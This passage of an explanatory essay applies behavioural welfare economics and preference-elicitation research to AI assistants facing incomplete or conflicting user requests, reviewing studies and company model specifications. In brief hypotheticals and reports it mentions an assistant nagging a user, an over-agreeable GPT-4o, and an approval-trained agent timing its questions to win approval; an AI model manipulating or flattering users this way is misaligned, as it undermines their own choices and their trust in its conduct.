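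P\* can have gaps even without ancillary conditions. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, but takes tea when offered all three. P\* ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice. It doesn't rank tea against juice, because the person has chosen each when the other was available. A helper who knew only the choices between pairs would find a cycle, so the guarantee depends on knowing what people choose from larger sets too.

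P\* also never overrules a choice. When the person chooses an option in any situation in the domain, P\* ranks no other available option above it. A ranking that left every pair unranked would have this property too, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* ranks every pair that any ranking with this property ranks. Suppose another ranking, Q, puts x above y and P\* doesn't. Then the person chooses y in some situation in the domain where x is available, so Q overrules that choice. Bernheim and Rangel therefore call P\* the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice.

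### Choices without a goal behind them

Bernheim and Rangel use a person's choices directly as a guide to what is better for that person, whereas the hidden-goal model treats choices as evidence of an underlying goal. They regard preferences and utility functions as useful for summarising and predicting behaviour, but give them no direct role in judging what is better for someone. Their framework therefore doesn't require a hidden goal to exist, be unique or be recoverable. The assistant would still have to predict choices it has never seen, but the same choices would give the same P\* whether they came from a settled ranking, competing impulses or a habit.

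Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains the appeal of this approach by listing six interpretations of the model behind the snack example, in which β reduces the weight of everything later. In one, the person has an irrational pull towards the present. In another, the person has an irrational anxiety about the future. In a third, a planner bargains with an impulsive partner inside the same mind. All six predict the same choices but have different implications for what is good for the person. Many of the differences concern only which part of the process is called a "preference", so Bernheim doubts that brain scans could show which interpretation is right.

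The framework still gives authority to choices, and this needs a justification. Bernheim offers three: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect in itself. The first brings back something a helper can't observe, and choices can also diverge from well-being. In one of Bernheim's examples, someone splits a prize fairly to avoid guilt, but might be happier if somebody else imposed an unfair split in their favour. If they always choose the fair split, P\* ranks it first. The framework is more convincing as a way to respect people's choices than as a measure of how well their lives are going.

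### No verdict is different from a tie

With equal numbers of bedtime and dawn choices, the standard method of inferring rewards found a difference of zero between the two classes, as if the person didn't care. P\* distinguishes conflict from indifference. Suppose the gym takes $1 off the evening class. An indifferent person would now always choose the evening class. The exerciser would probably still book the early class at bedtime, since they already go to the trouble of rebooking it every night. The discount improves the evening class but doesn't rank it above the early class. This couldn't happen if the two classes were tied, because anything better than one of two tied options is also better than the other.

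A ranking with gaps like this is called incomplete. In the exercise case, the gap comes from combining two rankings from different times, each of which may be definite on its own. People may also be unable to rank two options at a single moment, and several experiments have tried to detect this.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each pair, people could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know. To encourage honest answers, the researchers estimated each person's tastes from the ranked pairs, ignoring those marked "don't know", and used the estimate to determine some of the bonus payments. In all, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they said so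 in only about 3% of comparisons.

People seem to have distinguished "I don't know" from a tie. When shown two identical gambles, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were further apart. Uncertainty about the odds wasn't the main cause, since 37% of other participants still said at least once that they didn't know after being told the exact probability. These people seem to have been unsure how much risk they were willing to take, so more information wouldn't have helped much.

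The same 639 people also compared the gambles without being allowed to answer "the same" or "don't know". They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when those answers were available. Counting every reversal as a gap gives 98% of people at least one gap, which is too high, because even if people slipped on only 2% of their answers, more than 80% would reverse at least one of about 45 preferences. But slips can't easily explain a 14% reversal rate, and people were most likely to reverse their answers on the questions where others said they didn't know.

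In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), people could choose a bet on a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, choose a lottery with known odds, or let chance decide between the two. According to standard theories, a person should be willing to let chance decide only at the odds that make the two equally good. About half the participants made choices that didn't fit a broad class of models with complete preferences. Some might have randomised to hedge, so a second experiment tested whether people would pay to randomise. About half behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and Cettolin and Riedl found that mistakes and distorted probabilities couldn't explain the pattern.

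Both experiments rest on assumptions that others have questioned. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. In their own experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger, under a payment scheme designed to reward honest answers. Many choices fitted the standard theory, but many people made some choices that even very permissive models of complete preferences can't explain. Together, the experiments suggest that many people have gaps in their preferences but can rank most simple pairs.

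People also sometimes value two options equally. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* describes an experiment in which 138 people could choose more than one item from each of 50 sets of consumer goods. Most were close to consistent and had at least one genuine tie, so a helper shouldn't assume that every hesitation is a conflict.

### Several motives at once

In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman (2007) model a choice as a compromise among several conflicting preferences that the person holds at the same time, not as the pursuit of a single goal. In their model, one option is clearly better than another only if all these preferences agree.

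If one motive determined the exerciser's choices at bedtime and another determined them at dawn, unanimity would give the same result as P\*. The fee would rank last under both motives, while the order of the classes would differ. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the two approaches always agree if choices under each condition follow one consistent ranking and any set of options can arise under any condition.

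The approaches can disagree when the motives operate together. Suppose three motives vote at every hour, two for the early class and one for the evening class. The person always takes the early class, so P\* ranks it first. Green and Hojman still count the outvoted motive, but an observer can't tell from the choices whether any motive was outvoted, because a unanimous vote would produce the same behaviour. The observer can conclude only that every motive might favour the early class and that they can't all favour the evening class.

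This fits the way people often give up one thing they care about to get another. But a helper can say very little with it, even about someone whose choices are perfectly consistent. Bernheim also objects that Green and Hojman assume, without evidence, that motives combine the way votes do. A different rule could explain the same choices with different motives. Green and Hojman's approach would be more useful to a helper who had other evidence of a person's motives, such as what the person says about them.

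### Does the ranking say enough?

One contrary choice is enough to remove a comparison from P\*, so some economists expected P\* to leave many options unranked. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, checked this using students' laboratory choices among plans for receiving €48 in instalments and field data on grocery purchases.

| | Laboratory | Groceries |
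|---|---|---|
| People | 102 students | 1,193 single-person households |
| Choices | 22 each | Ten years of purchases |
| People with inconsistent choices | 53% | 100% |
| Pairs that P\* ranks, for those people | 80% | 99.2% |
| Average number of options left in each choice | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The students chose from about 2.5 plans at a time on average, so P\* usually narrowed the choice to one or two. This is good evidence that inconsistent people can still have mostly clear rankings. The grocery figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each household had 120 bundles to compare and few chances to contradict itself about any one pair. The data also didn't include choices from every possible set, so the proof that P\* has no cycles didn't apply, and Bouacida and Martin found cycles for 19% of households.

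An average over all pairs can also hide the pairs that matter. In the exercise example, P\* ranks two of the three pairs but doesn't rank the one the person keeps changing their mind about.

P\* can say very little about long-term plans. Suppose β is 0.95, each period is a day, and the person doesn't discount later rewards in any other way. In a single binding choice, they would give up a reward worth 1 today for any later reward worth more than 1/0.95, or about 1.05. But P\* also covers choices made in stages. The person may expect to give in to some smaller temptation while waiting, and so take today's reward instead. Bernheim and Rangel's theorem implies that P\* ranks a reward n days away above today's only if it is worth more than

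1/0.95ⁿ.

That is about 4.7 for a thirty-day wait and about 135 million for a one-year wait. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that in such cases P\* may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement.

### Who decides which choices count?

Removing choices from the domain can make the ranking more informative, because fewer choices are left to conflict. If a helper ignores choices made in stages and keeps only binding ones, the best savings plan is the one the person would commit to at the start. If a helper ignores dawn cancellations, the early class ranks first. Someone convinced that the bedtime self is the real one could therefore bring back the hidden-goal model by leaving the dawn choices out of the domain.

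Bernheim and Rangel try to prevent this by limiting the grounds for exclusion. They would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of traffic, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices made in sound ones. This definition is narrower than preference purification and doesn't assume an inner rational agent, because the error is about what the options are, not how much each is worth.

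By this test, a helper can disregard the alarm accidentally set for 6 p.m. The dawn cancellation stays in the domain because the person knows which class they are cancelling. Someone who thinks the person is too sleepy to understand would need evidence, such as the person later not remembering the cancellation.

If we ask a person which of their conflicting choices should count, their answer may depend on when we ask, like Joe's about the cake, so asking doesn't resolve the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel argue that these answers are themselves choices, to be added to the set we are considering, and that they may also conflict. Counting how often the person makes each choice doesn't work well either, because the count depends on how we divide up the situations, and a person may think most clearly in a rare one.

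A helper must also be able to exclude manipulated choices. If an app falsely shows the evening class as full, the person is wrong about the options, so the test applies. Threats need different treatment because they change the options themselves. Bernheim considers someone who chooses A over B when left alone but B over A at gunpoint. At gunpoint, the person is choosing "B and life" over "A and death", which doesn't conflict with preferring A to B.

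An assistant that nags someone until they give up early classes is a harder case. It has told no lies, and the person fully understands the options. Excluding that choice requires a standard of fair influence, which the test for misunderstanding doesn't provide.

So the framework still requires people to judge which conditions are legitimate. Its advantage is that they have to state these judgements, and others can check whether they affect the result. The two friends could each draw up a domain and compare the rankings. They would disagree about the classes, but both would put the fee last, and the assistant could act on that. If a domain were too broad, though, a single choice to pay the fee, made during a fever, would remove even this agreement.

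### Acting without a verdict

An assistant sometimes has to act before anyone resolves the conflict. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) argue that any method of turning incomplete preferences into a complete ranking requires a normative choice. An assistant that books the early class because it comes first in the timetable has made such a choice, even if its designers didn't intend it.

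If the person is available, the assistant can ask. It should accept "I don't know" as an answer, because forcing a choice can create a misleading record. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some people had to choose and others could put off the decision. Most people who put off decisions departed from the standard theory mainly by hesitating rather than contradicting themselves. People who had to choose were less consistent, although the gap seemed to narrow with practice.

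If the person isn't available, a reversible default may be the best option. The assistant could book the early class at bedtime and let the person switch in the morning. But if the gym charges for cancellations after midnight, the booking is no longer freely reversible, and the default favours the bedtime choice. A default can also influence what the person chooses later, so the assistant shouldn't treat their keeping it as strong evidence that they preferred it.

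Caution sometimes requires acting. If doing nothing would lead to the fee, the cautious course is to book one of the classes, since P\* ranks both above the fee.

The assistant also needs to remember what it has already given up. Suppose it holds a place in the discounted evening class and moves the person to the early class because P\* doesn't rank the discounted evening class above it. Later it moves them to the evening class at full price, because P\* doesn't rank the early class above that either. Neither move clearly makes the person worse off, but they end up in the same evening class and pay $1 more. The assistant can avoid this by comparing each new option with everything it has given up, as well as with the current booking.

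## AI assistants given an incomplete request

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) shows how an assistant can carry out a request and still get it wrong. In its example, a bank customer asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting a credit card payment at the end of the month but not saying so. The chatbot pays immediately from the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. The customer knew what they wanted, and one question would have revealed it. In the exercise case, the person would answer the same question differently at bedtime and at dawn. An assistant that receives a short request may not know whether the person has left out a fact or has conflicting goals.

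### Planning problems with part of the goal missing

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can work out what a request leaves out. They generated 500 planning problems in five standard settings, such as stacking blocks and operating planetary rovers. In each problem, an imaginary person had two to six goals. For example, the person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand. The researchers deleted one to five of the goals from the robot's instructions. They also gave the person two to four false beliefs about the starting position, so the plan the person had in mind wouldn't work.

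The models received the shortened instructions and the person's beliefs and plan, and had to name all the person's goals. The plan is a useful but ambiguous clue. If it includes calibrating a rover's camera, the person may want a photograph, or the step may serve none of their goals.

None of the four models tested (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B) asked a question unprompted. But the prompt required them to name the goals in a single reply, which gave them little opportunity to ask. The models are also fairly small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest assistants of late 2026. Many of the Mistral and Llama runs hit time or length limits, so the useful comparison is between Gemma and Qwen.

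Qwen found 75% of the hidden goals in the rover problems, but it named exactly the right hidden goals in only 56% of them. In problems about satellites, the figures were 55% and 15%. A gap like this is easy to produce. If a model has a 75% chance of finding each hidden goal, independently of the others, its chance of finding both of two is

0.75² ≈ 56%,

and with a 55% chance for each of three, it is

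0.55³ ≈ 17%.

This is only an illustration, because the real problems had varying numbers of hidden goals and models also lost marks for adding goals the person didn't have. But the difference matters in practice, because a chatbot that gets the amount, the landlord and the month right can still overdraw the account.

### What asking changed

In a second experiment, the models were told to ask questions first. Gemma asked two on average, Qwen four and Mistral six. A version of DeepSeek-R1, which had the full list of goals, answered the questions in the person's place. The table gives the share of completed problems in which each model named exactly the right hidden goals, with the final question worded the same way.

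| Setting | Gemma, without asking | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, without asking | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Preparing snacks | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Delivering packages | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Planetary rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Asking questions helped Gemma everywhere, and a great deal with blocks, but on the whole it did little for Qwen. One likely reason is that the answers led both models to add goals the person didn't have. The share of replies with at least one such goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

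Another problem is that the stand-in for the person often listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer. It also sometimes gave false information, such as that the robot's shortened list was complete. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of asking a good question from the effect of the answer's quality.

As with the synthetic patients choosing between kidneys, the researchers set the hidden goals themselves. A high score would therefore show that a model can identify a goal that exists, but not that people usually have a complete list of what they want in mind when they make a request.

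### Asking only when the answer matters

A tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they want to see. They don't mention this because they think every route goes that way. The assistant knows about the metro and sends them underground. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, propose a method for such cases:

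1. Consider the different beliefs the user might have about the city. For each, find the places that every route to the museum would pass through. These are the candidates for unstated wishes.
2. Look for a route that passes through all of them. If there is one, take it without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, ask about the candidates one at a time. Stop as soon as one route covers every remaining possibility, or when it becomes clear that no route can satisfy the user.

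Tulli and colleagues prove that the assistant should first ask about any places it can't reach. It would have to settle those questions eventually, and if the tourist insists on one of those places, no further question can help.

The second step is the most useful for an assistant that doesn't know what someone wants. If one plan satisfies every plausible wish, the assistant needn't find out which wish is real. This resembles unambiguous choice, where a helper acts on what a person's conflicting choices have in common. The step doesn't help with the exercise class, because the person wants one class and no class is both early and late. The method also assumes that users recognise their unstated wishes when asked and answer correctly, which is reasonable for a tourist who wants to see the river.

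### Learning rules about a user

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe CLIPR, a system that reuses a person's answers to avoid the tedium of asking the same questions every day. Someone who asks for a drink with their sandwich might want iced tea, water or coffee. CLIPR asks about preferences it doesn't yet know, such as temperature and sweetness, and turns the answers into short written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." If users start rejecting its decisions unexpectedly often, it can ask again. It adopts a revised rule only if the revision would have done at least as well as the old one on past decisions.

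Hyk and Saisubramanian explicitly assume that preferences are stable while the system is in use. The later questions are meant to correct misunderstandings, not to track changes of mind. Checking new rules against earlier decisions makes sense under that assumption, and it protects the rules from a single careless answer. But if someone's tastes had really changed, their old decisions would count against the new rule.

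The researchers tested the system with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On kitchen tasks, it picked the preferred action 83% of the time, compared with 50% for models that knew nothing about the user. The figures were 48% versus 28% for tidying a house, and 67% versus 31% for fetching objects. As in the planning problems, the preferences were set in advance. Another model played the user from a fixed profile of preferences and was told never to invent any others.

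Thirty people aged 18 to 30 also tried CLIPR. After asking at most five opening questions, it was right 84% of the time on familiar kinds of kitchen decision, against 69.5% for GATE, a system that also asks questions but works from the raw conversation. On unfamiliar decisions the two were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Participants found that CLIPR took less effort, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately.

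This is encouraging evidence that a few questions can spare people from giving a lot of instructions about drinks and snacks. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are stable, because the researchers used a fixed profile for each comparison to exclude changes of mind. People's agreement with the written rules is also less reassuring because many people in the choice blindness experiments accepted and defended views they had never expressed.

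One user said they were on a diet but liked sweet things, so fruit was better than chips. CLIPR turned this into a rule favouring healthy snacks. In an Amsterdam study, most people who chose fruit a week ahead changed their minds when the snack arrived. A rule like CLIPR's could accurately record the conversation and still select a snack the user doesn't want when it arrives.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

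Companies also give their assistants general guidance about incomplete requests. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave, in January 2026. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list five things for Claude to pay attention to:

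- Immediate desires: what the person is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from.
- Final goals: the purpose behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices.
- Background desiderata: standards the person might never think to state, such as staying in the same programming language.
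- Autonomy: the person's right to make decisions about their own life and work. Claude can object to the way someone wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it their way.
- Wellbeing: how the person's life goes in the long run. If someone says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the stress.

This list covers much more than a single hidden goal. It includes respect for autonomy, so a correct guess about someone's final goal doesn't entitle Claude to override them. The constitution still asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what the person wants, and the entry on final goals can lead it to guess at a deeper motive. Askell and Carlsmith limit such guesses by warning against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and by telling Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also criticize unnecessary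 questions during simple tasks.

The programming examples are easy because the considerations mostly favor the same response. Someone who wants the bug fixed tonight will still want a working program tomorrow. At 5:30 a.m., the exerciser's immediate desire is to cancel the class, but their final goal may be to get fit, and their wellbeing depends on both exercise and sleep. The five headings could help Claude notice this conflict, but they have no fixed weights to settle it. Respect for autonomy would probably lead Claude to cancel the class, perhaps after mentioning the pattern.

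### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for ChatGPT. OpenAI wants its models to consider the likely intention behind an instruction, but not to pursue goals they have invented for the user's benefit. For example, a model can help someone think through a dispute with a colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

When a request leaves something out, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and state that assumption, because the user can easily correct it. If someone wants a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use. If it is still unsure what the user wants, it should choose a response that is acceptable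 under all the plausible interpretations, much as the museum guide looks for a route that covers every wish.

These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 on topics such as teenage users and false premises, but list no change to the advice on asking questions.

In one example, OpenAI asks for a bolder guess about the user's motives. A user who is quitting their job tomorrow asks for help with a resignation letter, having earlier said that their priorities are a stable income and saving for a home. The approved reply reminds them of the savings goal and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI counts simply providing the letter as a violation.

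A reminder is reasonable here, since the user stated the earlier goal and may have forgotten it in anger. But they may also have thought about the money and decided to leave anyway. Giving the user the letter with a short warning would respect both the request and the earlier goal, while making them wait for it gives the earlier goal more weight. OpenAI does say that the model should respect the user's decision once they have understood the concern.

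For the exercise class, the more important rule is that a person's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. This is usually right, because people correct themselves. In the class example, it means that the instruction given at bedtime holds until the person changes it at dawn. Applied literally, the rule would also let Alice's request for fast food cancel her earlier instruction to refuse such requests. A model that considered the purpose of the earlier instruction might conclude that it still applies. In either case, the rule determines which instruction has authority but doesn't establish what she really wants.

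OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, and that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their documents as targets that their models don't always meet, so the documents are evidence of what the companies intend, not of how often their assistants ask good questions.

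### Standards for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. They don't think it should aim to match a person's preferences, because those shift over time and differ between situations. A system with a narrower job would follow standards suited to that job.

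People already judge human assistants this way. We expect a good secretary to keep confidences, pass on messages and check before spending a lot of money, without asking whether they have maximised their employer's utility function. For the exercise class, the standards might require an assistant to cancel promptly when asked, mention any fee and avoid nagging. It could meet these standards without deciding which of the two friends is right. Standards could also protect people other than the user. Someone who books and cancels fifteen classes has repeatedly held a place that another gym member might have wanted, and even a perfect account of the user's goal could leave out this effect on other members.

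Role standards include inferring what the client wants as one of an assistant's several duties, and they can specify what the assistant should do when the evidence conflicts. This is a response to the objection that role standards may still depend on a hidden goal, because a good assistant has to know what the client wants.

People who disagree about the assistant's role are harder to answer. One person wants an assistant that follows orders, and another wants one that pushes back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour many AI systems with different standards, which would let each person pick. But the exerciser might pick the assistant that pushes back at bedtime, then switch to the one that follows orders the next morning.

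Asking whether an answer is honest is different from asking whether someone likes it, because a person can recognise flattery and still enjoy it. Feedback that records only the enjoyment leaves out the judgement a developer would need to prevent another update like the over-agreeable GPT-4o. A defender of preferences could object that opinions about standards are also preferences, so negotiation only adds preferences up in another way, but this objection overlooks the difference between judging an answer honest and liking it.

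Negotiation also favours the people who get to take part. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. OpenAI found that they mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed some parts where they didn't. This is useful consultation, but it isn't negotiation, because the company kept the final decision. If affected groups had a veto, they might agree only on standards too vague to guide an assistant. Negotiation seems more convincing as a way to decide how assistants should behave when wants conflict than as a replacement for learning what people want.

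### One request, three designs

Suppose the exerciser writes at ten o'clock one night, "Book me a class tomorrow." Both classes have places, the assistant has the three-week log, and the gym now charges $5 for cancelling after midnight. Three designs would handle the message differently:

| Design | What the assistant writes | Choices it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and act | "I've booked the 6 a.m. class. Tell me if you'd rather have the evening one." | Past choices at bedtime |
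| Ask | "Would you like the 6 a.m. class or the evening one?" | The choice made now |
| Show options | "You usually ask for 6 a.m. at night, and usually switch to the evening class in the morning. Switching after midnight costs $5. Which would you like?" | The choice made now, with past choices at both times in view |

Suppose someone asks an assistant tonight to book an exercise class for tomorrow but doesn't give a time. The quickest option is for the assistant to guess. It can be almost certain that the person would say 6 a.m. if asked, but also fairly certain that they would cancel at dawn, which is a reason to book the evening class instead. Both predictions may be correct, so the designer has to decide whether the assistant should book the class the person would choose tonight or the one they are more likely to attend.

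Asking which class to book gives the person control, and it would be the best design if they had forgotten to name one. Here it adds almost nothing, because they will give the answer the assistant could already predict from the log.

Showing options gives the person information they may not have had in mind. The message includes when they made each choice but no guess about why. Calling the early class "the one for your fitness" would add such a guess and make the other class sound like a failure.

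This design has its own problems. Whichever class comes first may attract more attention, as the first food did in the cafeteria. Some people would take a nightly reminder of their cancellations as a reproach. The person also still answers at bedtime, so the message can't make the choice neutral between what they want at bedtime and what they want at dawn.

As a rough comparison, suppose the person spends 3 seconds a night reading the confirmation, 10 seconds answering the plain question, or 20 seconds on the options. Over 21 nights, that comes to about 1 minute, 3.5 minutes and 7 minutes. Fifteen late cancellations would cost $75, so if showing the options prevented two of them, the person would save $10 and spend about six minutes more than with the confirmation. These times are invented, and the reminder might not prevent any cancellations.

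More generally, a question is worth asking when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.

If a question takes 10 seconds and a mistake takes 5 minutes to fix, asking saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is above 10/300, or about 3%. Waking someone at half past five to ask a question is far worse than taking 10 seconds of their time. The formula works well for Rochester, where the user meant one city. For the exercise class, someone first has to decide what counts as a wrong guess. Counting every dawn cancellation as proof that the early booking was wrong assumes that the person's choice at dawn reflects their true goal.

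The best design depends on why the request is incomplete. A guess is fine when mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, and a plain question is better when one missing fact would make a serious difference. Showing options is worth the extra reading when a person's choices keep conflicting and the conflict leaves them worse off. Even then, the assistant shouldn't show options every night. It could offer once to remember an arrangement, such as booking the early class and cancelling it without comment if asked.

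### Agents that are always on

Always-on personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, have to make these choices much more often. An agent that can act without being asked might pay the rent when it is due. It may then have no request to interpret, so more depends on what the user has permitted in advance.

Checking every action with the user isn't practical. If an agent considers forty actions a day and each question takes 15 seconds, the user spends ten minutes a day answering and is interrupted forty times. OpenAI warns that too many trivial confirmations could train people to approve everything automatically. Their approval would then offer little protection and be poor evidence of what they want.

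OpenAI's approach is for the user and the model to agree on a scope that sets what the model may do, how much it may spend and when it must check with the user. For example, a model asked to book a business trip to London would propose the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, then ask for approval once. It may not go beyond the scope, even if that seems best for the user. It should also prefer steps it can undo, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. Similarly, an agent paying the rent could schedule the payment for the due date and tell the user, who would then have time to change the card.

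Every scope must also have an end time, after which the model stops until the user approves a new one. If an exercise agent's scope is renewed monthly, each renewal would be a good time to show the user how many classes they booked, cancelled and attended, and what they paid in fees. They could then judge the arrangement as a whole, which they don't do when booking at night or cancelling at dawn. They might give up on morning classes, or change nothing because they like having the option.

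An agent that is always on can also choose when to ask. It can ask at bedtime to get approval for an early class, or wait until dawn to get approval for cancelling it. An agent trained to win approval might learn this timing without anyone intending it. The user could guard against this by setting a fixed time for such questions in the scope, along with the spending limit.
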